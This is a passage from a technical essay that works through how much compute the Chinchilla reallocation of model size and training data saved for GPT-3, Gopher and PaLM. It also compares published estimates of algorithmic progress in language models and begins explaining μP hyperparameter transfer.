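M(C), a CEG function, equals 1 near 6 × 10^18 FLOP, where the two rules recommend the same model, and rises as the budget moves away from that point in either direction. It reaches 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and 11 at GPT-3's 3.15 × 10^23. Gundlach and colleagues also offer a simpler approximation for budgets from roughly 10^23 FLOP, 6.13 × 10^−12 · C^0.508, but it is inaccurate in this range. At GPT-3's budget it gives about 5, less than half the value of the full formula, because it drops the size penalty, which is still a ninth of the reducible loss there, and the power of 6.5 magnifies the omission.

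Gundlach and colleagues calculated the figure of 3.7 with the rounded original constants, and repeating the calculation with the Epoch refit lowers it to about 2.4. Their budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is an estimate for a typical notable model of 2023, not the largest ones. GPT-3 had used 24 times as much three years earlier. They acknowledge that nobody knows which rule many developers followed, so the calculation can't establish how much compute the new rule actually saved.

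### The models that developers trained

The same method works for any model whose size and amount of training data are known. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens in 2020. The arithmetic below uses the constants from the Epoch refit to find how much compute the best division would have needed to reach the same loss.

The budget was

C = 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

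The penalties for limited size and limited data were

482.01/(1.75 × 10^11)^0.3478 = 0.05926

2085.43/(3 × 10^11)^0.3658 = 0.13209.

GPT-3's reducible loss was therefore about 0.1913, and more than two thirds of it came from the shortage of data. For the best division of the same budget, the formulas for N* and D* give

G = (0.3478 × 482.01/(0.3658 × 2085.43))^(1/0.7136) = 0.1196

N* = 0.1196 × (5.25 × 10^22)^0.5126 = 5.3 × 10^10

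D* = (5.25 × 10^22)/(5.3 × 10^10) = 9.9 × 10^11.

OpenAI should have trained a model of 53 billion parameters on 990 billion tokens. The penalties for that model are 0.0898 and 0.0853, which add up to 0.1751. GPT-3's reducible loss was 1.0927 times as high. Raising this ratio to the power (α+β)/(αβ), which is 5.61 for the refit, gives the gain:

1.0927^5.61 ≈ 1.64.

The best division of compute would have matched GPT-3's loss with 1.92 × 10^23 FLOP, by training a model of 41 billion parameters on 780 billion tokens. By this measure, OpenAI wasted about 39% of its compute. The estimate depends on a small difference in loss, since the best division of the full budget would have lowered GPT-3's loss by less than 1%, from 2.008 to 1.992.

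The next table shows the same calculation for Gopher and PaLM, and for the original constants. Ho and colleagues report 1.44 tokens per parameter for PaLM, which corresponds to 780 billion tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Best division by the refit | Gain, Epoch refit | Gain, original unrounded | Gain, original rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10^23 | 53 billion parameters, 0.99 trillion tokens | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
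| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.04 × 10^23 | 67 billion parameters, 1.25 trillion tokens | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.53 × 10^24 | 154 billion parameters, 2.7 trillion tokens | 1.7 | 2.9 | 3.6 |

The refit column is the one to use. Rounding alone adds roughly a quarter to the gains from the original constants.

Gopher has the largest gain because it had the least data for its size, 1.1 tokens per parameter. A few models of the period were even further from the best division. Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens, according to Hoffmann and colleagues. The same arithmetic gives it a gain of 2.9 with the refit and 4.9 with the unrounded original constants. Google's LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters and 168 billion tokens, has a gain of 1.9 with the refit.

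The true gains could also be lower than the refit's estimates. *Chinchilla Scaling* gives a second set of constants, from a fit that includes the five unusual runs, and these reduce the gain to about 1.2 for GPT-3 and 1.4 for Gopher. That fit deserves less weight, but it shows that the gain could be below 1.6.

### What would developers have done otherwise?

The gain from the new division depends at least as much on the old division it is compared with as on the constants. At GPT-3's budget, Gundlach and colleagues' version of the Kaplan allocation is about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Their formula gives a gain of 11 over that division, or about 5.5 with the refit. But OpenAI never trained such a model. GPT-3 was a third of the size and was trained on three times as much text, so OpenAI had already avoided most of the waste that the formula attributes to the Kaplan rule.

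Other models besides GPT-3 also departed from the rule. Kaplan and colleagues noted that hardware constraints typically led researchers to train smaller models for longer than was most efficient. A model of 510 billion parameters would have been hard to fit on the hardware of 2020, even if it made the best use of compute.

Sources also differ on what the Kaplan rule recommends. For a budget of 10^21 FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues took it to recommend a model of 4.68 billion parameters, while the version that Gundlach and colleagues use gives 7.7 billion. They probably differ because Kaplan and colleagues stated their rule in terms of the minimum compute needed to reach a given loss, which assumes very small batches. A run with ordinary batches needs more compute to reach the same loss, so a given actual budget corresponds to a smaller model. Extending the 4.68 billion figure to GPT-3's budget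 with an exponent of 0.73 gives about 310 billion parameters and 170 billion tokens.

The table below shows the gain at GPT-3's budget for each of these baselines, again by arithmetic.

| Old division | Parameters | Tokens | Gain, Epoch refit | Gain, original unrounded | Gain, original rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 as trained | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Kaplan rule, lower reading | 310 billion | 170 billion | 2.9 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
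| Kaplan rule, higher reading | 510 billion | 100 billion | 5.5 | 8.4 | 11 |

The estimated gain varies by a factor of about two with the choice of constants and by a factor of more than three with the choice of baseline. The highest reading of the Kaplan rule with the rounded constants gives a gain almost seven times as large as GPT-3's actual division with the refit.

The baseline also determines whether the gain grows with scale. Under the Kaplan rule it grows quickly, because the rule's error in model size increases with budget. At PaLM's budget, the higher reading of the rule gives a model of 2.3 trillion parameters trained on 180 billion tokens, and the gain is about 10 with the refit. Google instead trained PaLM with 3.1 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and 2.6 times as many tokens, so N grew roughly as C^0.54, which is much closer to the Chinchilla exponent than to the Kaplan one.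 PaLM still had too little data, but by about the same proportion as GPT-3, so its gain was about the same.

Another possible baseline is training on about 300 billion tokens whatever the model's size, as Hoffmann and colleagues observed in most large models of the time. Because the data penalty then never falls, improving the model takes much more compute. By the refit, a model trained on only 300 billion tokens would need 2.2 trillion parameters and 6.7 times Chinchilla's compute to match the loss predicted for Chinchilla. Unlike the figures in the tables, this one starts from the new method's budget and measures how much compute the old method would have needed to produce an equally good model. It would be a fair measure of the saving only if developers had kept to 300 billion tokens indefinitely, and PaLM's training suggests that they were already abandoning that practice.

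The way developers actually divided compute between model size and data is the best guide to how much reallocation saved on the budgets of 2020 to 2022. Using it as the baseline assumes that they would have kept the same division without Chinchilla, though a developer planning a new model in 2022 might have moved further toward more data anyway. But it doesn't require guessing how closely developers followed a rule.

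### The test against Gopher

All these gains depend on a loss formula that DeepMind fitted to much smaller models. DeepMind tested its conclusion directly by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher. It chose a model size at the upper end of the range that its three methods gave, partly to limit how much text it needed. Chinchilla has 80 layers, like Gopher, but each is half as wide, so it has a quarter of the parameters. DeepMind trained it on nearly five times as many tokens as Gopher.

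Chinchilla did better than Gopher on almost every test. On MMLU, a collection of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%. It did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of varied and often unusual tests, it averaged 65.1% compared with Gopher's 54.4%, and did worse on only four. On RACE-h, a reading test made from high-school exams, it scored 82.3% compared with Gopher's 71.6%.

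These results make it very likely that Gopher was too large for its training data. They don't show how much compute the better division saved, because a difference in benchmark scores has no fixed equivalent in compute, and any estimate would depend on the benchmark. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, both models scored 81.8%, which would imply no gain. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, Chinchilla scored 43.6% without examples, compared with 29.5% for Gopher.

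Converting a gain in MMLU score into an equivalent increase in compute can be misleading. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, about 16 points less than Gopher, although Gopher used only 1.6 times as much compute and divided it no better between model size and training data. If compute alone explained that difference, Chinchilla's 7.6-point lead over Gopher would correspond to only about 1.25 times as much compute. But GPT-3 and Gopher also differed in their training data and other details, so this comparison can't be used to convert points into compute. A proper conversion would require training several models built like Gopher with increasing amounts of compute until one matched Chinchilla's score. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had only two comparable runs at this scale.

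Loss is easier to convert. The refit predicts a training loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla, a gap of 0.026, or 1.3% of Gopher's total loss. The unrounded original constants predict a gap of 0.046, or 2.4%. Some of the gap comes from Chinchilla using 17% more compute than Gopher, by the 6ND shortcut. If Chinchilla had used exactly Gopher's budget, the refit would predict a gap of about 0.021.

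Hoffmann and colleagues compared the two models' losses on test texts rather than the training data, so no measured gap corresponds exactly to these predictions. The closest comparison uses the Pile, a public collection of texts from many sources. They reported the loss in bits per byte, a unit that doesn't depend on how a tokenizer divides the text. On the part of the Pile drawn from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, the loss fell from 0.691 to 0.667, or 3.5%. Across the 19 parts they listed, the reduction ranged from 2.7% on mathematics problems to 16.5% on old books, with a median of 4.2%. All of these reductions are larger than either formula predicts for the training loss.

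This comparison is too loose to favour the original constants or an even larger gain, because each kind of text has its own irreducible loss and the formulas apply to DeepMind's training mixture. If the 3.5% reduction on web pages were treated as a reduction in training loss, then by the refit Chinchilla's result would be equivalent to 15 times the compute of the best-divided model that matched Gopher, rather than the predicted 2.3 times. No one has proposed a gain as large as 15 times from reallocation at this budget with the refit, and there are better explanations for much of the difference.

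First, Chinchilla may have seen more of the test material than Gopher did. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that its larger training set makes this more likely, so they put more weight on other benchmarks. WikiText-103, for example, is a test made from Wikipedia articles. Gopher's perplexity on it, which is the exponential of the loss, was 7.75 and Chinchilla's was 7.16, a difference of 0.079 in loss. But Chinchilla went through its Wikipedia data 3.4 times during training, while Gopher's data mixture and shorter run imply only about 1.5 times.

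Besides changing the division, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimizer it had used for Gopher. It also kept a more precise copy of the weights during training and modified the tokenizer and the mixture of data. In a trial with a 680-million-parameter model, the new optimizer and the more precise weights together clearly improved the loss. Some of Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher therefore came from better training methods, which a developer could have used with the old division.

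A smaller experiment by the same team isolates the effect of the division much better. With a budget of 10^21 FLOP, DeepMind trained one model of 2.80 billion parameters, close to its own recommendation, and one of 4.74 billion, close to what it understood the Kaplan rule to recommend. Both had the same batch size, learning rate and ratio of depth to width. The smaller model finished with the lower loss, which supports the direction of the correction but gives little evidence of its size at the frontier. The refit predicts a difference of only 0.009 in loss between these two models and a gain of about 1.11, while the unrounded original constants predict 0.015 and 1.17.

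The direct tests confirm that developers had been training models that were too large, but can't show whether the gain for Gopher was 2 or 3. The answer still depends on the fitted constants.

### A gain that developers can collect only once

A developer who moves from Gopher's division to the best one needs half the compute to reach a given loss. The developer's next model already uses the best division, so there is no further saving. M(C) continues to rise with the budget, but it then measures the extra compute required by a rule the developer no longer follows. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point about algorithmic progress in general, that a series of models can improve rapidly relative to an old method without improving relative to a more recent one.

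A single doubling is modest compared with the growth in compute budgets. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a gain of 2 equals about six months of growth, and GPT-3's gain of 1.6 equals about four. Developers can still lose a little compute by misjudging the best division, as Meta apparently did with Llama 3, but correcting the error would save only a few percent.

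Many developers have also given up part of the saving by training models smaller than the size that minimizes training compute, so that the models take less compute to run. Producing one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so Chinchilla, with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, already takes about a quarter as much compute to run. An even smaller model would reduce that further but need more training compute to reach the same loss.

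The table shows four ways of reaching the loss that the refit predicts for GPT-3.

| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Gain over GPT-3 | Running cost relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion | 0.30 trillion | 3.15 × 10^23 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 41 billion | 0.78 trillion | 1.92 × 10^23 | 1.64 | 23% |
| 21 billion | 2.0 trillion | 2.4 × 10^23 | 1.3 | 12% |
| 16 billion | 3.3 trillion | 3.15 × 10^23 | 1.0 | 9% |

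The model in the second row takes the least compute to train. Halving its size raises the training compute by about a quarter, which reduces the gain from 1.64 to 1.3, but it also halves the compute needed to produce each token. The extra training compute, about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, is recovered once the model has processed about 1.2 trillion tokens for its users. The model in the last row saves no training compute, but it takes an eleventh as much compute to run as GPT-3.

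According to Czech and colleagues, developers deliberately train small and medium-sized production models past the optimum, but often still train the largest models in a family close to it. The saving on training compute is therefore most likely to remain in the largest models.

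## How large a part of algorithmic progress was that saving?

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2014 and 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues can account for a factor of about 3,360 between 2012 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, the published gains from reallocation make up 7 to 14% of the first total and 16% of the second. The Epoch refit gives smaller gains for GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM, by factors of 1.6 to 2.0, which make up 5 to 9% across the two totals. Both totals are very uncertain, and the larger one may include little of the gain from reallocation.

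### A trend fitted to published models

Ho and colleagues collected results for over 400 language models from about 200 papers, and tested 25 models themselves. The results came from three standard test sets, two made from Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103 and WikiText-2) and the older Penn Treebank. They knew the test loss, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data for about 231 models, published between 2012 and 2023.

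They fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula to these models with one change. In place of N and D they used effective parameters and effective data, which grow exponentially with the year of publication, Y:

N_eff = N·exp(g_N·(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D·exp(g_D·(Y − Y₀)).

A model published later therefore performs like an earlier one with more parameters and more text. Because compute is proportional to N times D, the compute needed for a given loss falls at the rate g_N + g_D, halving every ln 2/(g_N + g_D) years.

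Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of this regression by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred version has separate constants A and B for each test set and omits irreducible loss, which they could not estimate well from their data. Its published coefficients imply that effective parameters grew at a continuous rate of about 6% a year and effective data at about 90% a year, so required compute halved every 8.7 months. The median over resampled data is 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. The ten best versions together give 7.8 months, with an interval from 1.5 to 17.6. The sum of the two growth rates can be estimated much better than either rate alone, because fits with a higher rate for parameters have a lower rate for data.

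The factor of 22,000 comes from extrapolating this trend over nine years. It corresponds to a halving time of 7.5 months, whereas a halving time of 8.4 months would give about 7,400. The ends of the 95% interval give factors of about 190 and 17 million. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no comparison between models in the dataset shows a gain even half as large as 22,000. This is partly because nobody trained early models with enough compute to make such a comparison possible.

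### Why the trend can't isolate reallocation

The regression uses publication date as its only measure of how good a developer's methods were. Better optimizers, network designs and training data arrived in the same years, so the regression combines their effects into one exponential trend. Compute also grew in those years, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger scale. Ho and colleagues recommend experiments to measure the gain from a particular innovation.

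They made an exception for the transformer, because their data included 103 transformers and 127 other models. They added a factor that multiplies every transformer's loss by the same amount, and found that the transformer lowers loss by 4.6% (interval 3.0 to 7.0%). At 10^25 FLOP, this is equivalent to 7.2 times as much compute (interval 3.3 to 45.7). By the conversion formula for a well-divided budget, loss in their main fit falls only as C^(−0.025), so a 4.6% reduction takes about 6.5 times as much compute.

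Reallocation is a further difficulty because it changes N and D, which are already inputs to the regression. Suppose two developers use the same compute in the same year, one on a large model with little text and the other on a smaller model with more text. The regression attributes the difference in their losses to N and D, and none of it to the date. If the fitted exponents were right, the trend would therefore contain none of the gain from reallocation, and that gain could not be a share of the 22,000. If the regression underestimates the benefit of extra text, the trend includes some unknown part of the gain.

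Ho and colleagues also divided the improvement between larger scale and better methods, using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3, growth in parameters accounts for 49% of the fall in perplexity, growth in data for 32%, and better methods for 19%. Across all the pairs of models they compared, better methods account for 5 to 40%. The newest models in these comparisons are GPT-3 and Gopher, so none had the Chinchilla allocation. If they had included Chinchilla, its additional text would have counted as growth in data, not as a better method.

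### Shares and months

Gains in compute efficiency multiply, at least in principle, so ordinary percentages don't add up to a whole. If reallocation gave a factor of 3.7 out of 3,360, removing it would reduce the total to about 910, a loss of 73%. Removing a factor of 352 for the transformer would reduce the total to about 10, a loss of 99.7%. Logarithms turn products into sums, which gives every factor a share that doesn't depend on the order of removal:

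share = ln(gain)/ln(total gain).

On a log scale, a twofold gain is ln 2/ln 22,000 = 0.69/10.0, or 7%, of a total gain of 22,000-fold, and a fourfold gain is 14%. At the ends of the trend's 95% interval, a twofold gain would be 4% or 13% of the total, and a fourfold gain 8% or 26%.

An innovation can save a lot of compute and still have a small logarithmic share of progress. Halving the compute of the final run is worth the same to a developer whether the total gain for the decade is 100-fold or 22,000-fold, but its share is 15% in the first case and 7% in the second. The share also shrinks if the period starts in an earlier year. It is useful for comparing innovations over the same period, but it is not the fraction of compute that developers saved.

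Another way to express the gain is the time that average progress would have taken to produce it. If methods improve by a factor r each year, a gain κ is equivalent to

12 × ln κ/ln r months.

If the compute required halves every 8 months, a gain of 2 equals 8 months of progress and a gain of 4 equals 16 months. GPT-3's gain of 1.6 equals a little over 5 months. These conversions use an average rate and don't show how much longer developers would have taken to build the same models without Chinchilla.

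### Progress assembled from experiments

Gundlach and colleagues instead measured individual innovations and combined them. They started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time, retuned the learning rate, and compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Most of the gains were small. SwiGLU, a newer activation function, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17 compared with its predecessor. Rotary encoding, which tells the network each token's position, gave a factor of 1.44 over the original transformer's scheme. Moving the normalization step earlier in each layer gave 1.87, and using the AdamW optimizer instead of plain stochastic gradient descent gave 1.67. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

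Next they tested whether such gains grow with scale. They trained modern transformers and "retro" transformers with four older components, both with 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. For each kind of model, they subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 from the best loss at each compute budget and fitted a power law in compute to the remainder. The exponents were 0.093 for modern transformers, 0.089 for retro ones and 0.067 for LSTMs. The two kinds of transformer therefore improve with compute at nearly the same rate, while the LSTM falls further behind as budgets grow.

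Gundlach and colleagues extended these lines to estimate the gains at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. That budget is more than 100,000 times the compute of their largest LSTM run, as estimated with the 6ND shortcut. They took one gain from other studies, a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token passes through only part of the network. The total gain has three parts.

| Change | Gain | Logarithmic share | Basis |
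|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer with the Kaplan allocation | 352 | 72% | Extrapolated scaling runs, adjusted for allocation |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla allocation | 3.7 | 16% | Calculated from the loss formula |
| Changes whose gain doesn't depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% | Experiments, plus 2 for mixture-of-experts |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% | |

The rounded factors multiply to 3,386, which is close to the published total. The factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts must already be part of the 2.6, because counting it separately would double the total. That leaves about 1.3 for the other changes in this group, which matches the measured difference between modern and retro transformers.

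The experiments did not test reallocation. All the transformers in the scaling runs had a sensible amount of data, and the extrapolated gap between them and the LSTMs is a factor of about 1,300 before the scale-independent gains. Gundlach and colleagues split this into 3.7 for reallocation, which they calculated from their formula, and 352 for everything else. A different estimate for reallocation would therefore not change the total. With the Epoch refit's gain of 2.4, reallocation's share falls to 11% and the other factor rises to about 545.

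The two factors also appear to start from different budgets, one from the newer method's and the other from the older method's. If 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is the transformer's budget, the printed fits imply that an LSTM would need about 1,400 times as much compute, which is close to the 1,300. If it is the LSTM's budget, the LSTM needs only about 230 times as much compute as the transformer. The 3.7 assumes that 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is the budget of a developer who follows the old rule. If that developer follows the new rule, the same formula gives about 7 and a share of 24%.

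Gundlach and colleagues tested how much their total depends on the difference between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's. If that difference changes by up to 25% either way and the loss at 10^16 FLOP stays as measured, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860, and the share of a 3.7-fold gain falls from 21% to 12% as the total rises. If the lines don't have to pass through the measured loss, the total ranges from 17 to 2.16 million, but many of those lines would contradict the experiments. The 25% is an assumption, not a measured error. The statistical error of the exponents is at most 0.001. The larger doubt is whether the LSTMs were as well tuned as the transformers, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930, about twice the present one.

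Gundlach and colleagues put the remaining gap between their total and Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000 at a factor of 6.5, and suggest that better data, better tokenizers and many small innovations could fill it. But the two totals cover different periods. Gundlach and colleagues describe the 22,000 as a figure for 2012 to 2023, while Ho and colleagues calculated it for the nine years from 2014. If the compute needed halved every 8 months for eleven years, the estimate would be about 93,000 and the gap would be a factor of 28.

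### Developers choose their own scale

An objection to Ho and colleagues' regression comes from Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The regression assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. In reality some are ahead of others, and a developer may decide how much data to use after seeing how well its methods work in small trials. If model size is no constraint and there is no irreducible loss, the true relation is

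ln L = ln B − β·ln D − β_year·(Y − Y₀) − β·ε,

where ε is the unobserved advantage of a particular developer. The regression omits the last term, and the estimated rate of progress, β_year/β, is biased if ε is correlated with D.

The bias could make the estimate of progress too low or too high. Developers with the most data may also have the best engineers, so the regression counts some of the engineers' gains as an effect of data and underestimates progress. But a developer with better methods may be able to beat its competitors with less data, and then the regression overestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, with a true rate of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 produced an estimate of 16.5% and a correlation of −0.5 an estimate of 93%. He warns that the exact numbers depend on how much developers are assumed to differ.

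Whitfill suspects that Ho and colleagues overestimated algorithmic progress, because their exponent for data is about 0.04, while experiments with fixed methods give about 0.37. They divide β_year by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

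A full ninefold correction is hard to believe, though. It would apply to the annual growth rate, so nine years of progress would shrink from a factor of 22,000 to about 3. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain from an LSTM to a modern transformer in models small enough to train in hours, where the transformer has the least advantage. Also, the experimental exponent applies only to the small part of the loss that more data can remove. In a regression without an irreducible loss, the exponent applies to a much larger part of the loss, so it has to be smaller to describe the same curve. Ho and colleagues gave this explanation little weight because adding an irreducible loss barely changed their exponents, but their data determine that term poorly. They attribute the low exponents mainly to the range of their data. About 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and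 10^22 FLOP, where the Kaplan and Chinchilla formulas have similar slopes.

Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass estimate and recommends experiments in which researchers assign the methods and the compute themselves. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments do this, so they avoid the bias, but they rely on a very long extrapolation.

### Overlapping gains and different starting points

Logarithmic shares add up to 100% only if gains multiply, and in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments they didn't. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that a modern transformer needs 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. On the logarithmic scale, the separate gains therefore add up to 149% of the combined gain. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that removing a component from a modern design does more damage than lacking it did in older designs, because the other modern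 components were chosen to work with it. They compensate by shrinking all the scale-independent gains in proportion. They had nothing to measure for reallocation, so they assumed that its gain multiplies with the rest. That gain probably overlaps somewhat with the gain from better tuning, because badly tuned small models contributed to the error in the Kaplan rule.

The starting point matters even more. In Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves by about 63% a year against LSTMs and not at all against ordinary transformers. Reallocation makes up 16% of the total gain measured from the LSTM, but 58% measured from a transformer with the Kaplan allocation, because the total is then only 3.7 × 2.6, or about 10. Both shares are valid, but the second starting point is better for explaining what improved language models after 2020.

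A similar problem arises when researchers look for models that match an earlier one with less compute. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to match the performance of Megatron-LM, GPT-2 and Gopher halved every 14.9, 5.9 and 6.9 months, respectively. In image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that required compute halved every 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, but every 0.7 months at 88%.

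Reallocation's share depends heavily on the transformer's gain, which makes up most of Gundlach and colleagues' total. They cite *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), which estimated a gain of 20 to 50 over the LSTM at about 10^19 FLOP and proposed that the gain grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues' own figure for 2017 budgets is about 77. They also attribute an estimate of 60 to Ho and colleagues, but Ho and colleagues were quoting an older study of translation systems. Ho and colleagues' own estimate is 7.2, and it hardly changes with scale (6.6 at 10^22 FLOP) because their regression lowers every transformer's loss by the same percentage. If 7.2 replaced 352 in the table above, the total would fall to about 70 and reallocation's share would rise to 31%.

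Sanderson and colleagues' other results support the view that most individual changes matter little. They found a gain of about 1.7 from components such as rotary encoding and layer normalization. It is less settled whether network designs differ in how fast they improve with compute. Gundlach and colleagues list earlier studies that found almost no difference in exponents between designs, and one on speech in which transformers improved faster than LSTMs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) nevertheless treats Gundlach and colleagues' own result as conclusive proof that it is wrong to divide capability by compute and call the rest algorithmic progress, as is usually done. Epoch AI is more cautious because the experiments were so small, and its judgement seems better.

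### Newer estimates of the pace

Most of the recent estimates of the pace of progress are higher than Ho and colleagues' original one, largely because they measure something broader. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates general capability instead of loss on a fixed text. Its main method gives a sixfold improvement a year, with intervals from 2 to 50, and direct comparisons between models range from 2 to 400. It does not test whether progress depends on scale, for lack of data. According to Epoch AI, which compiled these figures, Scher (2025) found a median of 16-fold a year from similar comparisons. Anson Ho's best guess is now about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. That estimate also covers improvements after pretraining, and he suspects that much of the gain comes from better data.

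Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined published training recipes from GPT-2 (2019) to OLMo-2 (2025) with public text datasets from the same period. They trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data gave a gain of 12.0 and better recipes a gain of 3.7. The 3.7 matches Gundlach and colleagues' figure for reallocation only by coincidence. Patel and Han looked for the best division of compute for every combination and tuned the learning rate for most, so their result leaves out most of what the Chinchilla rule and better hyperparameters contributed.

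They describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But the compute gains don't multiply. The combined improvement was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 gives 44. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* separately finds a similar rate, about 1.6-fold a year, with data and model size held fixed, which also excludes reallocation.

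The table converts gains from reallocation into months of progress at each of these rates.

| Estimate | Improvement per year | Gain of 1.6 | Gain of 2 | Gain of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, halving every 8 months | 2.8 | 5 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 8 months | 11 months | 22 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6 | 3 months | 5 months | 9 months |
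| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 2 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| Patel and Han, data and recipes | 1.57 | 13 months | 18 months | 37 months |

The first row suits Chinchilla best because Ho and colleagues measured progress in language-model loss over the years around 2022. The faster rates include data quality and some later training stages, and they draw on newer models. Even the first row is imprecise. With updated data, Epoch AI gives Ho and colleagues' estimate a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year, so a twofold gain could be equivalent to anywhere from 2 to 21 months of progress.

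All these rates treat progress as a function of time, although part of it came from growing compute budgets. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* separates out that part using figures from the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency improved 21,400-fold for developers whose budgets grew with the trend, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, it improved only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Reallocation contributed almost nothing to the 155-fold gain, since by Gundlach and colleagues' formula it improves efficiency by a factor of only about 1.07 at that budget.

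Forethought also argues that mixture-of-experts designs gain more at larger scales, and cites studies that found factors of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and 20 at 10^20. If the gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP were 7 instead of 2, Gundlach and colleagues' total would rise to about 11,800. Reallocation's share would fall from 16% to 14%, although it would have saved the same amount of compute.

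## How does μP carry hyperparameters from a small model to a large one?

Developers can also save compute with maximal-update parametrization (μP), which lets them tune settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one. This often fails under the standard parametrization (SP), the usual scheme for initial weights and learning rates, because the best settings change with the network's width, n, the number of values that one layer passes to the next.

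### Why the best learning rate moves

*Tensor Programs V* shows the problem in a small image classifier with two hidden layers. Between widths of 256 and 8,192, its best learning rate under SP shifted by about a factor of ten. The narrowest network's best rate gave very poor results on the widest one, or made training diverge. Transformers showed a similar shift. In a translation experiment, copying settings from a model a quarter as wide made the larger model diverge.

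A network simple enough to work out by hand shows the cause. It multiplies a single number x by n input weights, U, and adds up the results using n output weights, V:

f(x) = VᵀU·x.

Here VᵀU is the sum of the n products of matching weights. SP draws the input weights with variance 1 and the output weights with variance 1/n, so the output starts at about the size of x. One step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest training method, changes V to V + θU and U to U + θV. The number θ is the learning rate times a factor that depends on the training example but not on the order of magnitude of the width. The output becomes

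f(x) = (VᵀU + θUᵀU + θVᵀV + θ²UᵀV)·x.

The second term grows with width, because UᵀU is a sum of n squares that average 1. If θ is 0.01, this term adds about 2.6x to the output at width 256 and 82x at width 8,192. Keeping it constant would require a learning rate 32 times lower at the larger width. The image classifier needed a smaller reduction, so a single step of a linear network explains the direction of the drift better than its size.

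Lowering the learning rate for the whole network causes a different problem. The third term, θVᵀV, comes from the change in the input weights and stays near θ at any width. If θ shrinks as 1/n, the output weights keep changing but the input weights almost stop. Transformers have the same imbalance. After one step under SP, the scores for the possible next tokens grow without bound as width increases, and so do the attention scores, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The word embeddings, however, change by the same amount at every width. A learning rate low enough to keep the scores stable therefore leaves the embeddings of a very wide model nearly untrained.

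μP gives each layer its own scaling. In the example, it draws the output weights with variance 1/n², divides their learning rate by n and multiplies the learning rate of the input weights by n. The table shows the typical size of each term after one step.

| Part of the output | SP | μP |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 1 | 1/√n |
| Change in the output weights | θn | θ |
| Change in the input weights | θ | θ |
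| Both changes together | θ² | θ²/√n |

In a wide network, the μP output is therefore about 2θx, and each layer contributes half of it. A given θ has the same effect at width 256 as at width 8,192.

### The rules for each layer

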